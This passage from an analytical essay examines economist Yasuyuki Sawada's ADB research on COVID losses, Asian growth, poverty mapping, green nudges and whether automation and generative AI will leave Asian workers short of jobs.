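But that range left out what governments would do to help. *An Updated Assessment of the Economic Impact of COVID-19* estimated that policy could reduce the loss by 30%, to about $4.1 trillion, if countries contained their outbreaks in three months, and by 40%, to about $5.3 trillion, if they took six. Governments did spend enormous sums, so these figures are the fairer ones to compare with the actual loss in 2020, which was slightly above the higher one. The losses continued after 2020, and in January 2022 Gita Gopinath of the IMF put the cumulative total through 2024 at about $13.8 trillion. The May estimate was good for the first year, but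 the assumption that outbreaks would be contained within six months proved far too optimistic.

In early May 2020 Sawada was still presenting the bank's April forecast that developing Asia would grow by 2.2% that year, according to the Wilson Center's *Recap* (2020). The ADB cut the forecast to 0.1% in June, but the region's economy shrank slightly that year. By January 2021 governments across developing Asia had announced support packages worth 15.2% of GDP, but the figure for Central and West Asia was only 7.2%.

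### Why Asia grew

*Asia's Journey to Prosperity* (2020) is the bank's history of fifty years of Asian development. Developing Asia's share of world GDP rose from about 4% in 1960 to 24% in 2018, and the share of its people in poverty fell from 68.1% in 1980 to 6.9% in 2018. The book attributes these gains to markets, supported by governments that planned ahead.

The argument rests largely on the order of events. After the Second World War many newly independent countries protected their industries and tried to replace imports with their own products. From the late 1950s Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore turned towards exports and markets and grew fast, while China, India and others kept to planning and protection and did much worse. China began to open up in the late 1970s, Viet Nam and India followed, and all three then grew fast. In this account governments still had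 many tasks, including building roads and power stations, educating people and keeping the economy stable.

In *Governing the Market* (1990), Robert Wade argued instead that the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did much more than support markets. They steered credit and investment into industries that private investors would have neglected, and protected those industries while they became competitive. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) made a similar case for South Korea, where the state subsidised firms but demanded exports in return. If Wade and Amsden are right, a poor country that copies only the openness and the schools will miss an important part of what worked.

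The book counters that many Asian governments directed their economies but few succeeded. Before their reforms, India and China intervened far more heavily than South Korea ever did, and had poor results. Targeted support could help, but it also produced inefficient industries that governments found hard to abandon.

This argument works well against the claim that intervention is enough on its own, but less well against Wade and Amsden, who argued for the kind of intervention that made firms prove themselves in export markets. South Korea turned to exports and directed its industries during the same decades, so we can't tell from the order of events which mattered more. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because "forward-looking" support could include much of what Wade describes.

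In his own research, Sawada tested a hypothesis from the book's chapter on technology. *On the Two Catching-Up Mechanisms in Asian Development* (2021), which he wrote with Takuma Kunieda and two others, examines whether Asian economies first caught up by accumulating capital, then by imitating foreign technology and finally by innovating.

### Poverty maps and plastic forks

Household surveys, the basis of most of Sawada's earlier work, are expensive. A national survey can usually give a reliable poverty rate for a province but not for a village, because it visits too few families in each village. In 2020 ERCD's statisticians published *Mapping Poverty through Data Integration and Artificial Intelligence*, which used satellite images to map poverty in the Philippines and Thailand in finer detail.

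There were too few places with known poverty rates to train a computer to predict poverty directly from satellite images. The statisticians therefore first trained a neural network to predict from a daytime image how bright the same place is at night, a task for which satellites supply almost unlimited examples. To do this well, the network has to pick out features such as roads, roofs and fields, which are also related to wealth. The statisticians then used these features to predict the official poverty rates, applied the result to much smaller areas, and adjusted the estimates to agree with the official figures.

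Sawada reports that the predictions were generally in line with the governments' numbers and gave more detail. The adjustment partly guarantees this agreement, which makes it less impressive. The map's accuracy in small areas matters more, and the official figures offer little to check it against. Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), who introduced the method in *Combining Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Predict Poverty*, could check their predictions against village surveys in five African countries. The method was useful but explained only 37% to 55% of the variation in consumption.

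The ADB used the Philippine map during the pandemic to choose communities for Bayan Bayanihan, a food programme. A rough map is probably better than none for this purpose. Sawada also suggested that such maps could help to measure the pandemic's effect on poverty. That use seems less promising, because a family that loses its income in a lockdown still has the same roof.

The other project used records from Eleme, Alibaba's food-delivery platform in China. Eleme used to send disposable cutlery unless the customer declined it. Some cities then banned restaurants from supplying it unasked, and in those cities Eleme made "no cutlery" the default. Customers who went without also earned "green points", which they could put towards planting a tree. Sawada, Park and three co-authors measured the effect in *Reducing Single-Use Cutlery with Green Nudges*, published in *Science* in 2023.

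They compared Shanghai, Beijing and Tianjin, which had made the change, with other large cities that had not:

effect = (change in cities with the new default) − (change in the other cities)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all the cities alike, such as growing concern about plastic. The share of orders without cutlery rose by 648%, to about seven and a half times its earlier level. The percentage is large partly because few customers had declined cutlery before. The researchers calculated that the same change across China would save more than 21.75 billion sets a year.

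The effect is much too big to be an accident of which cities went first. Its cause is less clear, because the platform introduced the new default and the green points together. Other research on defaults suggests that the default caused most of the effect, in which case a platform could get most of the benefit without paying for any trees. The records also show only what customers requested, and a busy restaurant may include cutlery even when a customer has declined it.

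## His case that automation would not leave Asia short of jobs

In April 2018 the ADB used the theme chapter of its *Asian Development Outlook*, "How Technology Affects Jobs", to address the fear that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would put huge numbers of Asians out of work. A 2016 report for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, had found that 56% of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries faced a high risk of automation, according to Garton's *Don't fear the disrupter* (2018). The bank's economists concluded that there was good reason for optimism, and Sawada defended their conclusion in interviews, articles and lectures.

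He made this case more than four years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Automation then mostly meant industrial robots and software that followed fixed rules, and many economists thought that work requiring language or judgement was fairly safe.

In slides from April 2018, Sawada gave four reasons for optimism: machines often automate tasks rather than whole jobs, automation that is technically possible may not be profitable, rising incomes increase the demand for workers, and new occupations appear. In his December 2021 lecture, he added that ageing encourages countries to adopt technology.

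### Tasks and whole jobs

A job combines several tasks. Economists call a task routine if it follows explicit rules, which makes it easier to automate. They also class tasks as manual or cognitive, depending on whether people do them by hand or by mind. Soldering the same component onto circuit boards is routine and manual, while counting out cash in a bank is routine and cognitive. If a machine takes over the routine tasks, the worker may still have the rest of the job to do.

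Sawada's usual example was the bank teller. Cash machines took over counting money, and tellers spent more time dealing with customers. In *Asian Development Outlook 2018 Highlights* (2018), the Asian Development Bank estimated that 40% of manufacturing and service jobs in 12 Asian economies consisted mostly of routine tasks, but it expected many of those jobs to survive. That expectation is a fair correction to studies in which a job counts as lost once a machine could do most of it.

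But a machine that does part of a job can reduce the number of people needed to do the rest. *Will automation create jobs, or destroy them?* (2018), an ADB blog post, suggests that software might let a customer service agent handle four calls at once instead of one. The post presents this as good news because such agents would be in high demand. However, the company will need fewer agents unless the number of calls quadruples.

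Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and tellers kept their jobs. But the number of tellers in the United States fell considerably once customers could bank by phone. Automating tasks changes jobs, and whether enough jobs remain depends on demand. Some jobs consist of little more than one task. The ADB itself expected software to replace medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recordings.

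### Why sewing robots were slow to arrive

Sawada's best example of a machine that isn't worth its cost was the sewing robot. According to Coleman's *Chief economist says new trade pacts will offset impact of US-China tariff* (2018), he told Nikkei Asian Review that automated sewing was "technically feasible, but not necessarily economically feasible", and that the robots could not compete with capable, low-paid workers in Bangladesh.

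Suppose a sewing robot costs $12,000 a year to own and run and does the work of three people. It saves money only where a worker costs more than $4,000 a year. A factory that pays each worker $1,500 a year will not buy it, however well it sews. But if the robot's yearly cost falls below $4,500, the factory will start to replace people.

The pattern of robot use in Asia supported his case. In 2015 the electronics and car industries each had 39% of the region's industrial robots, but together they employed only 13.4% of its manufacturing workers. Makers of textiles, clothing, leather goods, food and drink had 1.4% of the robots and 31.4% of the workers. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose estimates of which jobs computers could do had alarmed many people, put the risk of automation for sewing machine operators at 89%. Economists at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, replied that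 if robots were used wherever it was technically feasible, poor countries would have more of them than rich ones, because more of the work in poor countries is routine.

Costs change, though, and as Chinese wages rose, China's purchases of robots grew by 106% between 2013 and 2016, compared with 65% worldwide, according to *Labor markets in the age of 4IR* (2019), slides by Sawada's colleague Khatiwada for an ADB lecture. Two months before Sawada's interview, Business Standard (2018) reported that machines could increasingly handle soft fabric, stitch pockets and attach belt loops. It also cited an ILO prediction that some Asian countries could lose more than 80% of their clothing and textile jobs.

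Sawada has been right about sewing so far. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Labour in low-wage countries can not be replaced by robots* (2018) reported that Crystal Group, then the world's largest clothing maker, also bet on human workers. In 2025 the trade magazine Textile Focus reported that robots still could not match skilled Asian workers for most types of garment, and that a T-shirt made by robots in Europe or the United States often cost more than an imported one. But machines might replace many of the workers who make basic garments, according to *Linkages among automation, job displacement and reshoring*, a study of Bangladeshi clothing firms. It found that automation helped firms grow and hire, but that unskilled employment fell in the long run.

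The argument applies much less to office work. Sewing is hard to automate because cloth is awkward to handle and labour is cheap. Answering emails involves no physical handling, and once a company has set up software to do it, each extra email costs very little, so low wages in Manila protect jobs there much less.

### Did demand create more jobs than technology removed?

The 2018 report's main evidence is a calculation of how employment changed between 2005 and 2015 in 12 economies with 90% of developing Asia's workers. The ADB's economists based it on the input–output table they also used to study the trade conflict.

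The idea is easiest to see with one product. If the labour needed per unit of output falls by 20% and output rises by 40%, employment becomes

0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12

times its old level, so it rises by 12%. With unchanged output it would have fallen by 20%. The extra output, made with the new methods, adds 0.8 × 40% = 32%, and −20 + 32 = 12. We could also count the extra output first, which gives +40 and then −28. The total is the same, but the size of each part depends on the order.

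For a whole economy, the economists multiplied the output formula from the trade study by the labour that each unit of output needs:

N = l(I − A)⁻¹f

Here N is employment, l lists the workers needed per unit of output in each industry, and A and f again stand for industries' inputs and final demand. Economists change one element at a time from its 2005 to its 2015 value and calculate how N changes. They also distinguish jobs that are lost from jobs that move. If Chinese clothing makers move sewing to Cambodia, the jobs still exist somewhere in the supply chain, but if machines do the sewing, the jobs disappear.

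The ADB estimated that higher productivity would have reduced employment by 66% over the decade, an average of 101 million jobs a year, if output had not grown. Higher demand added 88% over the same period, an average of 134 million jobs a year. This is consistent with a workforce of about 1.5 billion.

The difference between 134 million and 101 million is 33 million, but Sawada's slides put the net gain at only 17 million a year, or 11% over the decade, so other changes must have removed about half of the difference. Garton reported the 134 million as a net figure, which makes the gain look about eight times as large as it was.

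This calculation does not show that technology caused the extra demand, because it would have given the same answer if demand had grown for other reasons. Demand also grows when the population rises, governments build roads, banks lend more or foreigners buy more exports. The ADB argued that technology contributed by lowering prices and raising incomes, which is very plausible because a country cannot keep consuming more per person unless it produces more.

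Some readers took it to prove more than it could. In *Comments motivated by the employment challenge in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2018), the economist Jaime de Melo, who discussed the report at the ILO that April, summarised the result as a net gain in jobs from changes that technology had induced. The ADB's own researchers wrote more carefully, in *The Employment Effects of Technological Innovation, Consumption, and Participation in Global Value Chains* (Bertulfo, Gentile and de Vries, 2019), that technological change "was associated with" lower demand for labour. "Technology" is also a loose term here, because the ADB measured it by productivity, which rises with better management and better seeds as well as with robots.

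A more basic problem with counting jobs is that few people can afford to be out of work where there is little unemployment insurance, so total employment largely follows the number of adults. If automation pushed factory workers into selling snacks by the road, the count of jobs might hardly change. In its blog post, the ADB gave the median adult unemployment rate in the region as just 3% in 2015, but noted that people might work fewer hours than they wanted or be stuck in badly paid informal work.

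The bank later repeated the analysis for 16 economies from 2008 to 2018. Gentile (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Technology, Trade, and Consumption in Global Value Chains*, again concluded that demand had added more jobs than technology had removed, with a net gain of 7.2%, or 11.4 million jobs a year. The two studies cover different countries and years, so comparing them does not show that job growth had slowed. But the ADB expected the region's labour force to grow by 161 million between 2015 and 2030, or about 11 million a year. Job growth of 11.4 million a year would roughly keep up, with very little margin.

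The evidence on factories returning to rich countries is more reassuring. In 2015, only 10% of employment in the original 12 economies depended on final demand from advanced economies, and Bertulfo and colleagues found no major shifts in demand for different occupations as a result of factories moving back.

### New occupations and ageing workforces

The ADB compared old and new editions of three countries' official lists of occupations to show that technology creates new kinds of work. *Asian Development Outlook 2018*, a set of slides by the bank's deputy chief economist (Zhuang 2018), gives the periods compared.

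| Country | New titles | Job titles in latest list | New titles as a share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 120 | 3,600 | 3.3% | 2004–2015 |
| Malaysia | 28 | 2,338 | 1.2% | 1998–2008 |
| Philippines | 42 | 3,698 | 1.1% | 1990–2012 |

Between 43% and 57% of the new job titles were in information and communication technology. Not all of them required a degree. India's new titles included technicians who repair smartphones and install solar panels, according to Ravelo's *What does automation mean for Asia's job prospects?* (2018).

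The count of new job titles is the weakest evidence in the report. Each title counts once, whether it covers fifty people or a million, so the count cannot show how many jobs technology created. It also depends on when officials revise their lists. The Philippines added only about two titles a year while its call centres grew from almost nothing to a major employer.

The ADB's comparison with richer countries was a better argument. Health care and education provided 15% of jobs in the United States but only 3.5–6% in the poorer Asian economies it studied. Finance, property and other business services provided 19% in the United States and 1.5–6% in those economies. As incomes rise, Asians will probably want more nurses and teachers, but it is now much less certain that they will need as many clerks in banks and insurance companies.

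The new work also paid better. In five economies, employment in jobs that relied on non-routine cognitive tasks, social interaction or computers grew 2.6 percentage points a year faster than total employment. Real wages also grew faster in non-routine jobs than in routine and manual ones. The wage chart in Sawada's slides compares non-routine cognitive with manual work in India, Indonesia, Thailand and Viet Nam over periods of 8 to 14 years. It shows increases in dollars, which exaggerates the contrast if the better-paid group already earned much more. A 10% rise is $30 for someone who earns $300 a month and $10 for someone who earns $100.

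Sawada argued in 2021 that, as populations age, firms often automate because they cannot find enough young workers. A robot that replaces someone who has retired puts nobody out of work. This argument fits South Korea and China, and increasingly Thailand, but not Pakistan or the Philippines, where large numbers of young people are still looking for their first jobs. Automation in ageing countries may even harm younger ones, because once Korean or Chinese firms have paid to develop a cheap robot for their own workforces, a factory in a country with plenty of workers can buy it too.

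### The workers who would lose

Sawada warned that low-skilled workers were likely to see slower wage growth, which would increase inequality, and that people with weak basic skills would struggle to move into the new jobs. The ADB also expected some firms to close and leave their workers unemployed.

His remedies went beyond training. In *Asia must prepare today for tomorrow's jobs* (2019), an article for The Jakarta Post, Sawada argued that slow policy threatened good jobs more than technology itself did. He wanted universities to ask employers which skills they needed, and vocational colleges to give their students a route into higher education. He wrote that labour rules should protect workers rather than jobs. In his view, countries such as India and Indonesia should reconsider their strict limits on layoffs and fixed-term contracts, and introduce unemployment insurance, broad minimum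 wages, and health and pension benefits that workers keep when they change employers. The 2018 report also recommended more progressive income taxes and higher revenue from taxes on capital gains, inheritance and property.

The order of these reforms matters because a government can relax its rules on layoffs with a single law, but needs years and a lot of money to build unemployment insurance, and many Asian governments collect little tax. If layoffs become easier before the insurance exists, workers bear more risk than before. Sawada's own studies of Kobe and Pakistan suggest the harm could be serious, since households that cannot borrow have trouble getting through a bad year and would have even more trouble paying for a training course during one. Informal workers, who have no contracts for labour law to protect, would gain little from the change in the rules and would depend entirely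 on the new benefits.

### Outsourced office work and generative AI

The Philippines is the best test of the argument because so many people there work in business process outsourcing, which means doing office work for foreign companies, such as answering calls and keeping accounts. Call-centre jobs there rose from under 100,000 in 2004 to about a million in 2013, according to Galang's *How technology will change your job* (2018).

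The ADB expected the mix of jobs to change and the total to keep growing. It relied on projections by the industry's association, which Galang also gives. Between 2016 and 2022, the low-skilled share of jobs would fall from 47% to 27%, while the medium-skilled share would rise from 38% to 46% and the high-skilled share from 15% to 27%. Sawada's Jakarta Post article gives 46% as the projected high-skilled share, apparently confusing it with the medium-skilled share, which makes the projected shift to high-skilled work look much faster than it was.

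Other forecasts were more pessimistic. Khatiwada's slides cite an ILO estimate that 89% of call-centre workers were at risk, alongside the bank's forecast that employment would rise. By 2021 another ADB study, reported in the Manila Bulletin's *Digitalization seen to affect IT-BPO, manufacturing jobs* (2021), forecast that Philippine outsourcing and manufacturing would lose about a quarter of their jobs. That figure leaves out jobs that growth might add.

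The total kept growing, and the association counted about 1.8 million outsourcing workers at the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. This supports Sawada's argument about demand, although two years is a short time for companies to rewrite contracts and reorganise their offices.

Generative AI casts more doubt on his account of which work is safe. The 2018 report treated non-routine cognitive work as the growing, well-paid category that displaced workers should move into. The World Bank (2025) warned that AI increasingly threatens service workers in this category, such as interpreters, as well as those who do routine work. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025), Cucio and Hennig estimated that about a third of Philippine workers are highly exposed to AI. The most exposed are young, urban, female, well paid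 and college-educated. Outsourcing has the highest share of jobs at risk of displacement.

Workers who are highly exposed to AI will not necessarily lose their jobs. Cucio and Hennig judged that AI is likely to complement the work of about 60% of them, which may make them more productive. About 13% of all workers are highly exposed and in jobs that AI is less likely to complement. Estimates of this kind also measure what AI could do, not what companies will find worth paying for. Sawada made the same objection to the earlier forecasts about robots. It still applies to AI, but less strongly than it did to sewing machines, because using AI for office work costs so little.

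*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides the best direct evidence on call centres. They followed more than 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents solved about 15% more problems an hour on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced and little gain among the most experienced.

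This reverses the pattern the ADB had expected, in which technology mainly helps skilled workers. AI could let someone with a modest education do a better-paid job. But if agents solve 15% more problems an hour and customers have no more problems to solve, the company needs 13% fewer agents, since 1/1.15 = 0.87. Demand would have to grow by 15% to keep them all employed, and by much more if AI began to answer most customers without an agent.
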